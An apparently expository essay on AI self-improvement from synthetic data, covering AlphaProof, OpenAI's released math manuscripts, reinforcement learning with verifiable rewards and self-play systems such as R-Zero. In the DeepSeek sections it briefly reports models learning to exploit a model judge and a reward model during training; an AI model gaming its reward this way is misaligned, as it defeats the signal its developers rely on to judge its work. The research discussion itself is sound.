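Most mathematics has proof checkers, though it has no engine that can produce interesting theorems from random diagrams. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learns to write such proofs.

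Proving a theorem is like playing a board game. Each line of a Lean proof is a move that changes what remains to be proved, and the player wins when nothing remains. AlphaProof searches for a winning sequence of moves, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to try the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs.

Unlike a chess player, a system that proves theorems has no opponent to provide steadily harder practice, so it needs a large supply of problems of varying difficulty. Mathematicians have written many problems in ordinary language but far fewer in Lean. DeepMind used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems into Lean. This produced about 80 million Lean statements from about 1 million problems, according to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* from the education site DAIR.AI Academy.

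Many of those translations can be wrong without doing much harm. If the translator drops a condition, the new statement may be false, and AlphaProof will waste some time failing to prove it. If the statement is still true, proving it is useful practice, even though it differs from the original problem.

Some olympiad problems were still too hard for AlphaProof to solve, so it learned nothing from trying them. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*, AlphaProof generated many variants of the difficult problem and trained on those before returning to the original. If the problem was a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. The system therefore continues training during the exam, and what it learns from the variants it can solve may enable it to solve the original.

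At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth (Google DeepMind, 2024). Their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, but it took several days of computation (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025), whereas human contestants have nine hours. AlphaProof's developers also acknowledged that it had limitations with other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia press release, 2025).

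### What people supplied

None of the three systems started from nothing, although they needed very different things from people.

| System | What judged the data | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The result of each game under the rules | The rules, a way to represent each board and its moves, a network suited to grids, a limit on game length |
| AlphaGeometry | The deduction engine, which derives only valid facts | The rules of geometry, a formal language for diagrams, the procedure for generating and tracing proofs |
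| AlphaProof | The Lean proof checker | About a million problems, Lean itself, and the human text from which Gemini had learned |

AlphaZero is the clearest evidence against Reading 3, the view that improvement lasts only while people supply seeds, checks and goals. Once training began, nobody had to add anything, and the program kept improving long after it had passed the best human players. But it improved at only a single game, and before it could start on another, someone had to write that game's rules in a form the program could use.

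AlphaGeometry depended on people for its next big improvement. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a more expressive language for geometry problems, a faster deduction engine, better synthetic data and a new search algorithm. The original language couldn't express some olympiad problems, such as those about the path of a moving point, so more training data in that language would not have helped the system solve them.

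### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a much larger advance in mathematics. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on open problems in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science, grouped into 372 sets of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

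The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so dividing the 372 published groups of results by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

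A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

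About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest, and they have struggled with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

One of the best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that it had simplified his work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article. The same summary reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to obtain a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that researchers have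 verified it. A single second-hand report is weak evidence for what would be a historic result. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the claimed proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built.

Even if most of OpenAI's results hold up, they are hard to use as evidence about synthetic data. The company's announcement covers the number of attempts, the computation and the model's reasoning on ten problems, but not what the model trained on. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the start of training. By 8 September, OpenAI had announced the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Eleven days is very short for training a large model from scratch, so the company probably started from an existing model. The improvement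 could have come from reinforcement learning on checked proofs, better human data, a stronger starting model, or some combination.

A dispute over that solution shows why the training data matter. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account, in which he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI has denied the pair's allegations that it accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Without a full description of the training data,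 outsiders can't tell how much a result owes to practice on synthetic data and how much to recent human work.

### Exact rules and general skill

Sceptics can accept all of AlphaZero's results and still object that games and formal proofs have exact rules, while most of life doesn't. AlphaZero uses the rules to score finished games and, during its search, to work out what the board will look like after each move. A company deciding whether to launch a product can't calculate how customers and competitors will respond. It also can't practise the launch, as AlphaZero did with 44 million games, and the one result it gets comes months later and may have several causes.

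Li and colleagues found that a model can learn from a judge whose errors are mostly random, so the lack of an exact score may be a smaller problem than the lack of a simulator. A model can practise writing essays or contracts because the whole product is text that a judge can read immediately, but it can't practise running a clinical trial in the same way.

Even in mathematics, the exact check is incomplete, because Lean establishes only that a proof is valid for a formal statement. Someone still has to establish that the statement means what people think it means. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution with a Lean proof that another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, helped to produce. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying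 paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is probably still correct, but people had to read both versions to find the mismatch. A bad translation into formal language only wastes some practice time when AlphaProof is training, but it can be a serious error in a published result.

The second objection is that AlphaZero learned no general skill, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game. The chess network could not take a shogi position as input, because it was built for 119 grids of numbers describing the board and shogi used 362. Its output covered 4,672 possible moves, compared with 11,259 for shogi. AlphaZero fails the working test of generality, which is competence in domains where nobody made training data.

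The usual reply is that the same learning method worked for every game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that game-playing software could be "general *and* strong". Earlier champion programs relied on years of work specific to one game. AlphaZero used the same search, the same basic network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, even though shogi has about $10^{71}$ possible positions and chess about $10^{47}$.

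This reply is right about the method, but the sceptics' claim is about what the trained system can do. A method that can learn any game is valuable, and if a system could also identify new problems, write down their rules and train itself on them, it would have something like general intelligence. AlphaZero did only the training, after people had chosen the games and written down the rules. Silver and colleagues also didn't test whether practice at chess would help a network learn shogi faster, so their results don't show how much of its skill could transfer.

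AlphaProof comes closer to a general system, because Lean can express problems from almost any area of mathematics and one trained system can attempt them all. But DeepMind used a separate program for geometry at the 2024 olympiad. A language model can take questions on any subject, so researchers can train one on checked mathematics and measure whether it also gets better at other subjects.

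## Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's answers. The same model can also write letters and discuss history, so researchers can measure whether the training improves its performance on other tasks. RLVR is therefore the most direct test of Reading 2, the claim that an open loop improves a model only where something can check the answers and that the gain does not spread to other domains. Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

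### How the training works

A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as described in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16, sampled at a temperature of 1 so that they would differ.
2. A program marks each answer. In mathematics, it compares the final result with a stored one. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests.
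3. The training procedure compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

4. The procedure raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$, known as the advantage, and lowers the probability of the others. A cap limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of any one answer, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a recent copy of itself.

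Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

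Each answer gets its reward only at the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this creates a basic difficulty, because a single reward doesn't show which steps earned it. Training raises the probability of everything in a correct answer, including false starts and lucky guesses. It still works because false starts also appear in wrong answers, where training lowers their probability. Over many answers, these changes tend to cancel, while the steps that help become more likely.

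### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RLVR directly after pretraining, without first training it on worked solutions written by people. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. DeepSeek did not use a model as a judge for these questions because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such a judge.

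The main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Using the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The average human entrant scored well below 77.9%.

The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step, though nobody had shown it examples of this. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers, since accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

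The marks contained very little information. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so all the marks together carried less than 0.7 megabytes. The base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A gain of 62 percentage points from so little information suggests that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge. However, computation can also produce a lot of skill from a little information, as it did for AlphaZero.

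DeepSeek leans towards explaining R1-Zero's abilities by what the base model already knew. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already propose plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. That text also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore seen a great many human worked solutions during pretraining, and learned without them only during reinforcement learning.

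### One attempt or 256

Researchers try to separate new ability from better use of old ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose that a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. After training, the model solves 90 of the problems in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other 10. Its pass@1 rises to 72%, but its pass@256 falls to 90%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 114 attempts.

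The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one good answer. Someone with a reliable checker that is easy to run could instead let the base model try hundreds of times and keep whatever passes, though this takes much more computation. Pass@1 can rise a lot even if the model has not learned to solve any new problems, so a large rise does not settle the dispute about new capability.

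### The case that training only sharpens the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossing in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared publicly available RLVR models with their base models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models always did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

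The same trade-off appeared within a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. A set of 256 random numbers between 0 and 999 would include the right answer to an AIME problem about 23% of the time. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it did so for five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

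Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models remain "bounded" by their base models. They argue that RLVR makes good answers more probable but doesn't create new ways of reasoning. With each of the six training algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to restore some of its lost variety helped only slightly.

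They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own likelier answers. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the test covered only two problems and averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely produce. A single token to which the base model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 0.7%.

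Distillation gave a different result. A small Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a later relative of R1-Zero, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that distillation, unlike RLVR, can introduce new patterns of reasoning. But these patterns were new only to the student. The teacher had itself been through large-scale RLVR, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had the patterns before that training.

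AlphaZero improved far beyond its starting point by a related method, but it used a search that could find better moves than its network would choose alone. In these RLVR experiments, the model only sampled its own answers, which were then selected among in training. Yue and colleagues suggest that poor exploration may explain the limit. They restrict their finding to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change it.

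An early reply, *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by Cai, Fang and colleagues, cites it for the more qualified point that the training must also be carefully controlled. That qualification matters because pass@256 got worse as Yue and colleagues trained their model for longer.

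### How better steps make a new task solvable

Another reply is that sharpening what a model can already do, as RLVR does, doesn't rule out new capability. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the task with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the probability becomes $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The model becomes more than 350 times as likely to complete the task, even though its accuracy on each step less than doubles.

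With 256 attempts, the untrained model would still have about a 22% chance of completing this ten-step task at least once, so a sceptic could call the ability latent. That claim is much harder to defend for longer tasks. At 20 steps, the untrained model would need about a million attempts on average to succeed once, while the trained model would succeed on 12% of its attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested the idea with four artificial systems of algebra, designed so that models couldn't rely on memorised examples. In one, the model combines two groups of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 problems that each required a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems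 that required two to five.

A base model had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, which Wang and colleagues count as reliably solvable. Its average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Across the models, the product of the accuracies on the separate steps also predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96, as the argument requires.

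A model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 2%, so the failures don't prove that it can't solve the problem. In the researchers' illustration, a model with a 30% chance on each of five steps completes the task 0.24% of the time. It has a nearly three in four chance of failing all 128 attempts, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000. The base model could therefore have solved some of the newly solvable problems, given enough attempts.

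The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a capability. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's capacity if the model can solve it in a realistic number of attempts. Wang and colleagues say the capability is absent if exhaustive sampling fails. Neither definition gives a natural cut-off for the number of attempts. For anyone using the model, going from one success in 400 attempts to three in five is a new capability in practice.

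The experiment is good evidence that practising easy operations can enable a model to solve harder combinations of them, even with no combinations in training. It is not evidence that the improvement spreads to a different domain, because the combinations used only operations the model had practised. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered. RLVR maximises the average reward, so it can make some skills worse if others improve enough.

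### Problems that a model never solves

Composition can't help if it requires a step that the model has no chance of getting right. Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and such groups are common for hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong 85% of the time.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues proposed giving the model a little help with these problems. In each of three rounds of training, they first let the model try every training problem up to 256 times to find those near or just beyond the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems. Finally, they used GRPO to train it on hard problems that it had some chance of solving.

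Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but they must also have failed on 38 that the base models had solved, because the total unsolved fell only to 350.

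The use of a teacher weakens this as a reply to Yue and colleagues. They had already found that distillation can extend what a model solves, and the worked solutions provide a small amount of distillation. Cai and colleagues compare the base model, ordinary RLVR and their full method, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the choice of problems. A few dozen solutions is very little data for distillation, but even a few examples can teach a model a useful approach.

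Some of the numbers also need checking. The paper reports a pass@1 of 63.9% for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of problems, but a more detailed table gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as the score with two attempts. The pass@256 figures are consistent. Several starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. If the test settings lowered the scores, for example by cutting long answers short, some of the improvement may have come from the models adapting to those settings.

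### A few decisions that change the answer

Pass@k measures what training achieves but not how. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the parts of an answer that account for the improvement in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-4B, a small base model, with a version of it trained with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 on a test of 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The first experiment sharpened the base model directly, without any training. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. If RLVR only favoured answers that were already likely, this should have reproduced much of its gain. On an easier set of problems, the method recovered only about 18% of the gain, and on AIME it was no better than always choosing the most probable next token.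 The test isn't conclusive, because the method is hard to run on long answers, and it nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result.

They then let the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models ranked different tokens as most likely. This happened at only about 4% of positions. The combination scored 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training. The replacements also changed the text that followed them, and the average answer grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's.

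The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. This can't have taught it any mathematics, so about a third of the gain came from prompting an ability it already had. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Most of that additional gain disappeared when the researchers used the base model's own most likely tokens at the same positions, so it depended largely on the trained model's choice of tokens.

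The gain also did not come from inserting more second thoughts. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position cut its score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, under 3% of the replacements were words like "Wait", and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The important thing seems to be choosing when to stop and check, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" may have been more a sign of better reasoning than its cause.

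The results with many attempts complicate the idea that RLVR narrows what a model can do. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model had lost its lead, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%, which is significantly more than the trained model but just short of significantly more than the base model. The trained model's learned choices therefore helped on a wider range of problems than it solved alone in 256 attempts, provided that the base model's variety was kept.

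Zhang and colleagues' results make "only sharpening" a misleading description of RLVR, though the researchers don't claim that it created reasoning the base model could never have produced. Training changed specific decisions, and a general preference for probable answers did not reproduce the effect. Together with the arithmetic of composition, this suggests that RLVR starts from things a model can sometimes do and can still enable it to complete tasks that were previously out of reach in practice. So far, experiments have shown this only over short runs, in small models and within mathematics.

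### From checked answers to other tasks

The second part of Reading 2 concerns other domains. Studies of RLVR often use "out of domain" much more narrowly than the working test of generality requires. Yue and colleagues, for example, trained models on one collection of mathematics problems and used another as the out-of-domain test.

DeepSeek's intermediate results are more informative. After R1-Zero, the company built DeepSeek-R1 in stages and tested the model after each one. It started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning focused on reasoning problems, fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included writing and other general tasks, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. Comparing scores before and after the first round of reinforcement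 learning gives a rough measure of how far the gains spread.

| Test | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | Final DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chat replies) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
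| ArenaHard (quality of chat replies) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The gain extended beyond competition problems to exam questions, although many MMLU-Pro questions involve mathematics or science. It hardly extended to general conversation, where one measure of chat quality rose by 5.7 points and the other fell by 3.8. Guo and colleagues also conclude that reasoning-focused training had limited influence on tests of user preference.

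A computer can check the instruction-following test, which sets requirements such as a minimum number of words. The score still barely moved until later stages trained the model on general instructions. Apparently, to improve at a task, even one that a computer could check, the model had to practise something sufficiently similar.

This evidence comes from a single model, released in January 2025, and doesn't include a comparison with the same amount of another kind of training. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems without being fine-tuned first, scored 77.9% on AIME but only 68.9% on MMLU-Pro. The high score on exam questions may therefore have depended partly on the fine-tuning.

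Chat quality improved most once a reward model, which scores replies, judged it directly. DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies that its own DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and used the scores in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. During that round, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. Improvement therefore does not require an exact check, which counts against the strict version of Reading 2.

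Those scores probably overstate how much the replies improved. DeepSeek created the comparisons with the same prompt format that ArenaHard uses, so the model was trained against a judge much like the one in the test. A learned reward model can extend reinforcement learning to writing and conversation, but DeepSeek limited this stage to a few hundred steps because further training led the model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

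Even within programming, a check has to be fast enough to use in training. Evaluating answers to software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, so DeepSeek-R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, despite its large gains on competition programming. Competition programming and software engineering share far more skills than algebra and letter-writing do, yet training on the first did little to improve performance on the second.

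## Models that set their own problems

In RLVR, people still supply the problems. A model that could write its own could practice new kinds of problems without people preparing them first. Since 2025, researchers have built several such systems, which are the closest existing approach to a model that bootstraps itself. In most of them, a language model acts as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them and trains on the results.

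### Checking answers by running code or by voting

Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero in 2025. One model both sets the problems and solves them, and every problem is about a short program, so a computer can check the answer by running the code. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Absolute Zero's three types of problem. One such program might double a number and add 3. In a deduction problem, the solver gets the program and the input 5 and must find the output, 13. In an abduction problem, it gets the program and the output 21 and must find an input that produces it. In an induction problem, it gets only examples, such as 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 4 → 11, and must work out the program. Running the code provides a signal from outside the model, so the loop is open, as AlphaZero's was.

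R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced the same year, uses mathematics problems with no program to run. The solver writes several answers to each problem, and the most common answer counts as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 1 if four answers agree, 0.5 if six agree and nothing if all eight agree. The solver then practises on the problems near the halfway mark and gets a reward for each answer that matches the majority. No outside judgement enters, so R-Zero is a closed loop.

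R-Zero's rule favours problems of useful difficulty, because marking an answer right or wrong gives the most information when the solver succeeds half the time. But the solver's answers can agree and still be wrong, and the vote is less reliable when the answers are split. R-Zero therefore gives the highest rewards to problems whose supposed answers are fairly likely to be wrong.

Both methods still produce gains. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran them on the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 46.5% with Absolute Zero and to 48.9% with R-Zero. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 49.3% to 52.7% with Absolute Zero and to 54.7% with R-Zero. R-Zero's gains are further evidence that a closed loop can raise a model's scores.

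Absolute Zero's gains are more interesting for Reading 2, because the original system practised only on programs it had written itself (Mishra, 2026, *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*). Some of the benefit evidently spread from code to mathematics, though the two domains are closely related.

The evidence that the gains spread more widely is weaker. In the rerun, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.2% on the MMLU-Pro exam questions before Absolute Zero training and 52.7% after. But *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.7% for the same untrained model. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from how the researchers ran the test, for example if the untrained model often failed to put its answer in the expected format.

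### What "zero data" leaves out

The names of these systems refer to "zero data", meaning that nobody gave them a set of problems to practise on. The models had already learned programming languages, mathematical notation and what a good exercise looks like from pretraining on human text. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the pretrained model as the source of information for both writing and solving problems, and describe the two as different ways of processing what it already contains.

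If the gains depend on that inheritance, they should vary with the starting model, and they do. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 10.4% to 14.9% on AIME 2024 and from 7.2% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. The same method slightly lowered both scores for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 5.9% and 0.4%. Qwen also improved at mathematics after training on its own unfiltered text, while a Llama model didn't. The R-Zero comparison is imperfect because the Llama model had received further training after pretraining and the Qwen model had not. Llama's low starting scores could still contribute to the difference, because a model that rarely solves competition problems produces few correct answers to vote for.

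### How long the gains last

Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base. With all six, the model improved, levelled off and then got worse. The table shows four of the methods, including the researchers' own simplified "bare loop" and R-Diverse, a later method designed to keep the problems varied.

| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|
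| Bare loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% |

The most detailed results are for the bare loop. The paper's main text calls this run R-Zero, but the appendices describe it as the in-house loop and list R-Zero separately. The steep fall after round 4 therefore happened in the bare loop, while R-Zero itself peaked much later and lost less. The paper also dates the start of the bare loop's decline to round 9, although its own figures show that accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% by round 8.

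The absolute scores are also puzzling. In another table, the untrained model scores 68% on MATH, the collection of competition-style problems that these runs supposedly used. Differences in how the model sampled its answers could explain part of the gap, but the direction of the curves is more reliable than the scores themselves.

By the end, the bare loop had lost variety as well as accuracy. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. This is worse than the trade-off Yue and colleagues found in RLVR, where models lost variety but became more reliable on a single attempt.

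Counting rounds is a poor way to compare studies, because each team decides how much training a round contains. Chu and colleagues found that R-Zero peaked at round 2, not round 9, on the same base model. In their own system, a round gives the solver only 15 training steps.

### Measuring what a new round adds

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by saying that the loop runs out of new material. To measure this, they train a small language model on the problems and answers from one round, then see how well it predicts those from the next. Let $\bar{\ell}(D)$ be its average loss per token on data set $D$. The *learnable information gain* of round $t$ is

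$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1}),$$

where the small model has trained only on $D_{t-1}$. If its loss is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. If the new round merely resembles the old one, the gain is close to zero. For a small model that fits the old data perfectly, the formula becomes

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}).$$

The first term measures how far the data distribution has moved between rounds, and the other two measure how much less predictable the data have become.

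In the bare loop, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across all six methods, it fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. The researchers argue that further training then mostly reinforces answers the model already tends to give. Their sampling settings exclude improbable text, so rare but correct solutions gradually disappear. Sumit and colleagues traced part of the overconfidence in their own loop to the same kind of setting.

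Despite its name, the measure detects novelty, whether or not it is learnable. A proposer that began writing random digits would score a high gain because the small model could not predict them. Epiplexity, which counts only structure that a model can learn, would be close to zero for the same data. A low gain also doesn't mean that the model has finished learning, since accuracy kept rising for up to four rounds after the warning.

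The researchers used the measure to build a training method called ATRI. It gives more weight to problems and answers that are surprising to the small model, and stops training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. With the 4-billion-parameter model, ATRI averaged 53.6% on the seven mathematics tests, but only 50.2% without either the weighting or the stopping rule. The stopping rule accounted for most of the difference.

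Early stopping preserves the gains from the good rounds but doesn't add to them. It also isn't clearly better than the ordinary practice of stopping when accuracy on a held-out set of problems no longer improves. Across the six 15-round runs, checkpoints selected with the new rule averaged 46.3%, compared with 47.0% for the ordinary method. The new rule's advantage is that it needs no problems with known answers. To go further, Wang and colleagues had to add problems from public mathematics collections, which raised ATRI's average by another 2.1 points.

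### Three conditions for continued improvement

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues argue that self-play needs a third role, a verifier, and that all three roles must improve together.

1. **The roles must differ in difficulty and keep pace with one another.** Writing or checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The improved solver must then pass its ability back to the other two, or its problems will become too easy and its marks unreliable.
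2. **Capacity must grow.** A model of fixed size, with a fixed limit on how long it can reason, will eventually be unable to absorb the richer data that the loop produces.
3. **The system must look for outside information.** It should choose new documents or environments according to what the solver currently gets wrong, because a fixed collection eventually becomes familiar.

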